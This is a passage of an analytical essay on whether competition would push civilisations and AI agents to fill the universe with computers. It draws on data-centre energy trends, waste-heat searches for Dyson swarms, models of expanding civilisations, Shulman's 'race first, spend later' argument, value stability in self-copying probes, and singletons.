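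Enlit also reports that the electricity needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, a tenfold fall and 50 per cent more electricity would mean 15 times as many tasks. Customers are apparently responding to cheaper computing by buying so much more that its share of resources rises. In the earlier model of growth, the share rises when computing can easily replace other inputs (σ above 1). The rise is weak evidence for a high σ, because demand for AI would have grown somewhat even at constant prices, and today's response may not last once computing takes a large share of the economy.

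But if data centres' electricity use kept growing by 17 per cent a year and all other use by a little under 3 per cent, as in 2025, data centres would use half of the world's electricity in about 31 years, by the formula for two types growing at different rates. This is not a forecast, and the IEA's projection implies slower growth of about 14 per cent a year to 2030. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) puts growth in electric vehicles' electricity use even higher, at 38 per cent in 2025, but few people infer that electric vehicles will keep expanding without limit. New technologies often grow quickly until they have met most of the demand for them.

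### Profit or rivalry?

Companies might be building data centres because they expect customers to pay for more computing, or because they fear losing customers to rivals who build more. The reason matters for whether competition would drive agents to maximise computation, because rivalry could push spending beyond what customers want, while the expected profit from selling more computing stops growing once customers have enough.

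Spending figures alone can't separate the two. Suppose a company can build a $10 billion data centre that will earn $12 billion, including $5 billion from customers who leave its rivals. The company gains $2 billion, so it builds. But the industry earns only $7 billion more and is $3 billion worse off. If every company faces the same choice, they would all gain from an agreement to build less.

The IEA expects the pace of building to depend on market sentiment, especially expected returns and the availability of finance, which suggests that companies build for profit. The joint jump in spending could reflect either profit-seeking or a race, because companies would raise spending together whether they were copying rivals or responding to the same rising demand. A better test is what happens when expected returns fall. Companies that build for profit should cut back, while those in a race may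 keep going because the first to stop would fall behind.

The autumn of 2026 may provide such a test. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. It is too early to say whether companies will cut their plans. Local opposition can also limit construction. Residents often object to new data centres because of electricity bills, water use or noise, and can persuade officials to refuse permission.

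These brakes work because companies led by people do the buying, and other people lend the money and control the land. The data centre boom is therefore evidence about the market version of the argument, but not about selection among AI agents, because AI systems don't yet own the data centres they run in or pass on a share of their earnings to copies of themselves. So far the market has quickly raised computing's share of electricity use from a low level, and investors and voters can still slow that growth.

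### Looking for waste heat

If competition had already filled other planetary systems with machines, astronomers might be able to detect their waste heat. Machines at 300 kelvin would emit it mostly as infrared light with a wavelength of about 10 micrometres.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years, using data from three surveys, including one by the infrared space telescope WISE. They found seven candidates with unexplained extra infrared light, all of them M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. If swarms produced the extra light, the swarms would be at 100 to 275 kelvin and would capture 7 to 17 per cent of their stars' output.

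In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars and took spectra of five of the ten. The spectra looked like those of ordinary adult M dwarfs, so the heat was unlikely to have come from the dusty discs around young stars.

Distant galaxies that happen to lie behind the stars now seem to explain most of the candidates. WISE blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so a dusty galaxy next to a star can look like extra heat from the star. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked nine of the ten in older images and radio surveys. They found clear contamination for B and C, weaker signs of it for five more, and no sign of it for D and I. Radio observations had already identified a galaxy behind the remaining candidate, G.

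Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, then observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. Each has a galaxy about one arcsecond away that supplies the extra infrared light. A swarm would have been too close to its star for Webb to see as a separate object. D had passed the check of older data despite its galaxy, so passing the same check is only weak evidence that I has no such galaxy.

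Suazo and colleagues had argued that chance alignments that precise were unlikely. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives an average of 2.4 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that a star may be in that group only because a galaxy behind it made it bright enough to detect. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives 60 alignments. That is too high, because other steps in the search would have excluded many of them, but a rare coincidence can still produce a handful of convincing candidates among so many stars.

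Other astronomers look for galaxies full of swarms. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculated upper limits on the waste heat from 19,617 nearby galaxies. They conclude that at most 0.016 per cent of such galaxies could be converting starlight equal to at least 21 per cent of the Milky Way's output into heat at 300 kelvin. If a fraction *p* of galaxies had such swarms, the chance of finding none among N galaxies would be (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/N.

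Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) object in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that Huang and colleagues compared the heat from every galaxy with the Milky Way's starlight instead of that galaxy's own. In a galaxy a tenth as bright, the same heat would be ten times as large a share of the starlight. Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and black holes of each one using 24 wavelength bands. A swarm should dim a galaxy's visible light and brighten its infrared light by the same amount. Dust has a similar effect, but it also reddens the light from glowing gas, which swarms around stars would not do.

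To test the method, the researchers added simulated swarms of eleven strengths, including zero, to the data for every galaxy. In galaxies that form few new stars, the method could detect swarms capturing as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. None of the 129 real galaxies showed signs of a swarm, so probably fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

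The galaxy limits from these searches apply to warm radiators. A film at 30 kelvin gives off most of its heat near 100 micrometres, far beyond WISE's 22-micrometre limit. Curtis and colleagues describe an earlier search of about 3 million galaxies for very cold radiators, but that search could rule out only completely enclosed galaxies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that civilisations using a whole galaxy's energy are rare or absent, but argues that machines could still have spread quietly. Astronomers also could not tell from waste heat whether a swarm ran computers or greenhouses.

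### Expanding civilisations we could not see

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues argue that much of the universe may already be occupied even though our sky looks empty. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls and lasts until another one displaces it. They expect selection to produce such civilisations, since species and cultures have often spread into new territory when they could.

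The model starts from how early we appeared in the universe's history. Suppose that advanced life requires *n* steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that all of them happen within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival with a deadline, after which grabby civilisations have filled the universe and no new ones can arise.

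"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. In its model, we don't see them because they expand at close to the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, the formula for a pellet's warning time gives a billion years' warning of settlers who start a billion light-years away and travel at half the speed of light. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the warning falls to 110 million years. Most observers who could see such fast settlers would soon be reached by them.

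The assumption about hard steps is disputed, as Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, points out. Kipping's simpler model drops it. Galaxies occasionally produce a self-spreading technology at a constant rate, and it travels outwards at a fixed speed. If X is the average number of these waves that could have reached a given galaxy by now, the fraction of galaxies already taken over is

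1 − e^(−X).

The waves have taken over half of all galaxies when X is 0.69, and 99.9 per cent when X is 6.9. If waves started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and moved at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have taken over half the universe if about one galaxy in a million had produced one. X grows with the cube of the speed, so at nearly the speed of light one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Our galaxy has apparently not been taken over, so either such waves are extremely rare or we are in one of the gaps between them.

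Neither model requires expanding civilisations to compute much, but both show that a few of them could matter more than all the civilisations that don't expand. In Hanson and colleagues' model, if more than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations became grabby, we shouldn't expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy.

It is also quite possible that no other civilisations exist. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that people expect a crowded galaxy because they multiply single guesses for quantities that are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the galaxy contains 1,000 other civilisations and a 90 per cent chance that it contains none. The average is 100, but we are probably alone in the galaxy. Using realistic uncertainties, the paper finds a substantial chance that there is no other intelligent life in the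 observable universe.

How strongly the empty sky counts against the claim about competition depends on the chance that no other civilisation is near enough for us to see. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that civilisations do or don't end up filling their surroundings with hot, visible computers. If they put the chance that no one is near enough at 90 per cent, an empty sky should lower their belief in the claim only from 50 to 47 per cent. If they put it at 10 per cent, their belief should fall to 9 per cent. This assumes that the computers would be running now. If civilisations were waiting for a colder universe, as Sandberg and colleagues proposed, the empty sky would be even weaker evidence against the claim.

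## Could agents hold back without being outcompeted?

The spread of farming shows how competition can change the world without anyone choosing the result. Farmers got more food from each hectare than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or became farmers. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that early farmers ate worse and had more disease, so most people would probably have rejected farming, but nobody in the Stone Age could reject it for the whole world.

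Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this kind of outcome an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen beforehand. A world full of computers would be an evolutionary future only if the agents there at the start would have refused it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that the people living in an evolutionary future will probably find it reasonable, and that it might even turn out well. Assadi also concedes that early farmers left no written accounts of their lives, so the account of early farming is only a plausible outline.

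### What could stop a race

Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban unwanted practices that give their users an advantage. Strong coordination between separate states could do the same without a central authority. A strong defensive advantage would let a community ignore its rivals, because they couldn't take what it has. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands may have had this kind of protection until ships could reach them, and some still live much as their ancestors did.

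Today's rich countries seem able to sustain uncompetitive choices, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. Income per person can't grow indefinitely on a fixed stock of resources, so population growth may eventually catch up with economic growth. New technology has also arrived so fast that selection has had little time to remove institutions poorly suited to it, but there would be enough time once technology stops improving.

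If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions fail, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Multiplying invented numbers of 60, 70 and 50 per cent gives 21 per cent. A 20 per cent chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to AI systems would lower this to about 17 per cent.

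Assadi concludes that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident that at least one condition will hold. That is right, but moderate confidence in each condition is enough to make someone very confident that at least one will hold. Someone who is 79 per cent sure of each of the three conditions in turn gets a lower bound of 0.21³, or less than 1 per cent, on the chance of an evolutionary future. The bound covers every unwanted outcome, including a world overrun by weapons or by simple self-copying machines, so the chance of a world overrun by computers is lower.

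### Agreements between rivals

Two agents that would both gain by building fewer computers still have to trust each other. Assadi gives the example of two states that dispute some resources. If both agree that the first state would win a war 60 per cent of the time, they could avoid the war by giving that state 60 per cent of the resources. But the extra resources make it stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more later.

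One proposed remedy is a large deposit that a state forfeits if it breaks an agreement. Another is a "treaty bot", a robot that the rivals build together to enforce the agreement. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that two countries could design all their military and police AI systems to uphold the same treaty, if each could verify the other's systems.

But verification might fail. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest whose entrants wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate but would accept fake warheads. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead.

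Waste heat would help inspectors enforce a treaty limiting computation. A neighbour with an infrared telescope could see when an agent had started to use much more of its star's light. However, the neighbour could not tell whether that energy was running computers or something else, such as greenhouses, and an agent that switched to reversible computing could compute more with the same power. Heat would therefore make it easier to enforce a limit on energy than on computing.

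Agreements can also work without an outside enforcer. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves, which was fairly easy because a cheat would turn up in someone else's spot. Agents around different stars could go years without seeing a cheat, and responding would take years more.

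### Race first, spend later

Some agents might not need to end the competition, because they could expand as fast as anyone and then pursue their own goals. Carl Shulman argued this in a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

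Both the Locusts and the Eudaimonians would send out probes that copy themselves at each stop. A probe needs engines, fuel, factories and perhaps many exabytes of technical knowledge (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The Eudaimonians' instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might add a billionth to that store of knowledge. Shulman guesses that this would slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

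The size of the penalty matters a great deal. Suppose the two civilisations start a distance D apart and expand at steady speeds, one slower than the other by a small fraction ε. If every place goes to whoever arrives first, the slower civilisation ends up enclosed in a ball about D/ε wide, and the faster one gets everything outside it. The results below assume a starting distance of 10 light-years and ignore the expansion of space.

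| Speed penalty | Width of the slower civilisation's territory |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 light-years |
| 1 in a million | 10 million light-years |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion light-years |
| 1 in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years |

Distant galaxies are receding, and Shulman notes that only those within a few billion light-years are potentially reachable. Without this limit, even the smallest penalty would eventually leave the Eudaimonians with a negligible share. But cosmic expansion would end the competition before a one-in-a-trillion penalty had any effect, so the two civilisations would share the reachable universe about equally. With a penalty of one in a million, the Eudaimonians would be surrounded, but their territory would still be large enough to contain the Milky Way and Andromeda.

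Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would have to burn resources for speed as the Locusts do, for instance by taking apart solar systems to launch faster probes. At first this would be worthwhile to them, because reaching more galaxies would eventually let them create more happy lives. As the reachable universe filled up, extra speed would gain them less and less, and they would have no reason to burn the last places they settled.

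In a comment under Shulman's post, Robin Hanson agreed that patient colonists could end up with a large share of the unburned resources, but said that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". They would have to compete as hard as everyone else for billions of years and start spending only where they had fallen too far behind to affect the frontier. Someone replied that writing self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

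The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that selection favours patience, whatever an agent's values. Any agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whether it wants happy people or copies of itself. For example, if two equally wealthy people earn 5 per cent a year on their wealth, and one spends a fifth of that income while the other reinvests it all, the second will be about 120 times as rich after 500 years.

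Patience benefits an agent only if it eventually gets to use the resources it has saved. An agent that starts spending while its rivals are still investing falls behind them, so it needs either an end to the race or safety from attack. *Should we expect the future to be good* adds that even if people with good values gain most of the influence, they may still fail to make the future go well.

### Keeping the plan intact

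Evolution on Earth depends on copying errors, and such an error could turn a probe into a Locust by removing its instruction to create happy lives. Shulman expects these mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer in machines than in animals, because a computer can compare several copies of its data. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that the chance that random errors damage a majority of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

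Suppose a probe's instructions take up one gigabyte, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about 8,000 errors a year. If the probe keeps seven copies and resets every bit to the majority value once a year, the chance that the majority is wrong for any given bit is about 3.5 × 10⁻²³ each year. Over 10 billion years, the chance of any wrong bit would be about 0.3 per cent. This assumes that errors strike each copy independently. An impact could destroy all seven copies at once, but the probe would then stop working rather than become a Locust.

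Even a perfectly copied agent can drift, because it changes as it learns. Humans seem to store their values in a tangle of habits and intuitions, and if AI systems do too, new experiences could shift what they want. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system for each hard decision, or asking many copies with different experiences and following the majority. If each of eleven copies has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 0.03 per cent. This again assumes that the errors are independent, and copies that had all learned the same misleading lesson would vote the same way.

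The authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. But they mostly have in mind an institution with no serious rivals, which could tolerate slow and wasteful safeguards. A commenter on Christiano's essay worried that the agents humans can build in time with stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if they could survive without it.

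The race between Eudaimonians and Locusts shows how strict this requirement could be. If the probes travel at nearly the speed of light and stop every 1,000 light-years, an extra day at each stop to check for drift slows them by about three parts in a million. The Eudaimonians would then end up in a territory less than 4 million light-years wide. They could avoid most of this loss by checking in flight, when the probes' computers are mostly idle.

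### The same computers, different purposes

Shulman's argument suggests that an agent could compute as much as its rivals and still choose what to compute. Selection would then determine how much agents computed but not what they computed. Agents in one galaxy might run simulations of happy people, while agents in another might search for large prime numbers.

An agent has much less choice while agents are still competing to expand, because using computers for anything other than growth slows it down. The slowdown may be small, though. Suppose that agents that put all their resources into growth expand by 2 per cent a year. An agent that sets aside 1 per cent of its resources for other purposes would then expand by 1.98 per cent a year, and rivals that set nothing aside would need about 69,000 years to go from a millionth of the total resources to half. If the agent set aside 10 per cent,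 they would need about 6,900 years.

When the race ends, an agent that values forests can dismantle its computers and plant trees. The fraction of matter made into computers could therefore rise during the race and fall afterwards. It would stay high only if the winners wanted something that computers provide or still needed them for defence.

Competition could also change the agents themselves. Assadi considers digital minds that copy themselves and gradually lose whatever doesn't help them compete, much as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Nick Bostrom, they lose conscious experience because it brings no economic advantage. The Eudaimonians' plan would then fail because no one who wanted to carry it out would be left.

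*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) points out that human values came out of harsh competition for limited resources. So competition doesn't always destroy what people care about. But human values developed among animals that lived in groups and raised children, and the same pressure on machines that copy themselves could produce something very different.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, asks whether good values have a built-in disadvantage against "locust-like" ones that seek only growth, even if people can give AI systems whatever goals they like. One reader of the talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, and thought that serious countermeasures would be necessary if attackers in space have the advantage. The whole argument depends on how well agents can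 defend what they hold, because the Eudaimonians' plan is worth little if someone can take their galaxies once they stop racing.

### Holding on to the winnings

Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument that defenders have an advantage because an invader has to stop when it arrives. An attacker can use a large launcher at home to speed its ships up, but it cannot count on having one at the other end to slow them down, so the ships must carry fuel for braking. If a ship travels at half the speed of light and its exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, it must set out with 243 kilograms for every kilogram that arrives, while the defender has a whole star system to build with.

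If defence stayed that strong, settlers could keep whatever they reached first, as Hanson expects them to do behind the frontier. Forethought adds that the first allocation of star systems would then matter a great deal, whether they went to the fastest settlers or the highest bidders.

Defensive advantages on Earth, such as those of castles and trenches, lasted only until attackers found a way past them. Kleitz (2025) argues in *In Defense of Space Offense* that conflict in space favours the side that seizes the initiative. However, the article is about military operations by today's states, over distances much shorter than those between stars, so it is weak evidence about interstellar invasions.

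Long-range weapons such as fast pellets are a more serious threat to large computers, and owners who scattered their hardware to avoid them would reduce its computation per unit of volume. In the comments under his post, Shulman also accepts that the need for defence could spoil very long-term plans, such as using a star's energy slowly over trillions of years while the universe cools. An agent that feared attack could still compute quickly and benefit before anyone arrived, so insecurity would push it to compute early and give up any gain from waiting.

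### A single decision-maker

Agents under a single decision-making order, or singleton, would not need to defend themselves against each other. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counts a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful AI system as possible singletons. A moral code could also be one if it spread everywhere because its followers gave each other preferential treatment. A singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a democratic state does.

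Bostrom argues that a singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful race for space. It could also change which traits succeed, for example by taxing whatever it wanted less of. A singleton could use these powers to limit computing, but it would have no reason to if more computing served its own goals.

The main risk is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation. If one state adopts a disastrous policy today, people can leave, other states can overtake it, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. A singleton would face none of these checks because nothing would exist outside it. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, and that stagnation might even help it survive.

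A singleton would also have to form in time to stop the race. Hanson argues that while a centre is still growing and innovating, it can overrun unauthorised colonists by sending better ships later. As progress slows, it loses that ability, and colonists who are far enough away can ignore its threats.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. Assadi notes that, despite the long historical trend towards larger states, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that a world government might not last. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a government that survived for a million would last for only a thousandth of that time. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution run by AI systems could last for millions and perhaps trillions of years, unless it met aliens who were already stronger.

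Meetings between civilisations could restart the competition. By Bostrom's definition, a government of the Earth is not a singleton if independent colonies or aliens are within reach. Assadi credits Finnveden with observing that the problem returns every time civilisations from two planets meet. A singleton that had limited its own growth might then face one that had not.

Even so, competition between singletons would be a weak form of selection, because selection needs many competitors and many generations, and there would be too few of both if singletons met only once in hundreds of millions of years. A single lost war could still destroy a civilisation that had held back, so a cautious singleton would arm its borders. If defenders had a strong advantage, it could use most of its interior for whatever it valued.

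### Would satisfied agents stop growing?

Agents might also hold back because they have enough. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that evolution often favours cooperation and that extra resources bring less and less benefit. Suppose one of two foragers finds a great deal of food and the other finds none. If the lucky one shares, both survive. If not, the other starves, and when the survivor's luck turns, they starve too because nobody is left to help them.

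Vallstrom thinks that old civilisations and advanced AI systems would be under the same pressure, and that wealth would make them more cooperative, because they lose less by sharing when extra resources add little. They would then have no reason to fill a galaxy, which could also explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. Vallstrom notes that animals generally don't reproduce as fast as they can, and that human birth rates are falling as people get richer.

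Diminishing returns do not necessarily lead an agent to stop expanding. Vallstrom cites evidence that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If an agent's benefit is the natural logarithm of the energy it uses, going from humanity's present power use to the whole output of the Sun adds about 31 units. Going on to 100 billion such stars adds another 25, so the agent would still have good reason to expand. It would stop if its benefits levelled off completely, or if the stars took too long to reach. An agent whose only goal was to perform as many operations as possible would not have diminishing returns at all.

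Cooperation need not slow expansion. Hanson suggests that an intense race for space might favour groups of colonists who cooperate closely, divide the targets among themselves and keep others away. Such groups would gradually take over more of the frontier. Farming villages also depended on cooperation, and they displaced hunter-gatherers.

Restraint also has to be nearly universal to leave a galaxy empty. If each of 10,000 civilisations independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would do so is about 1 in 22,000. Even if strong defences let those civilisations keep what they had, unclaimed matter would go to any civilisation that kept expanding.
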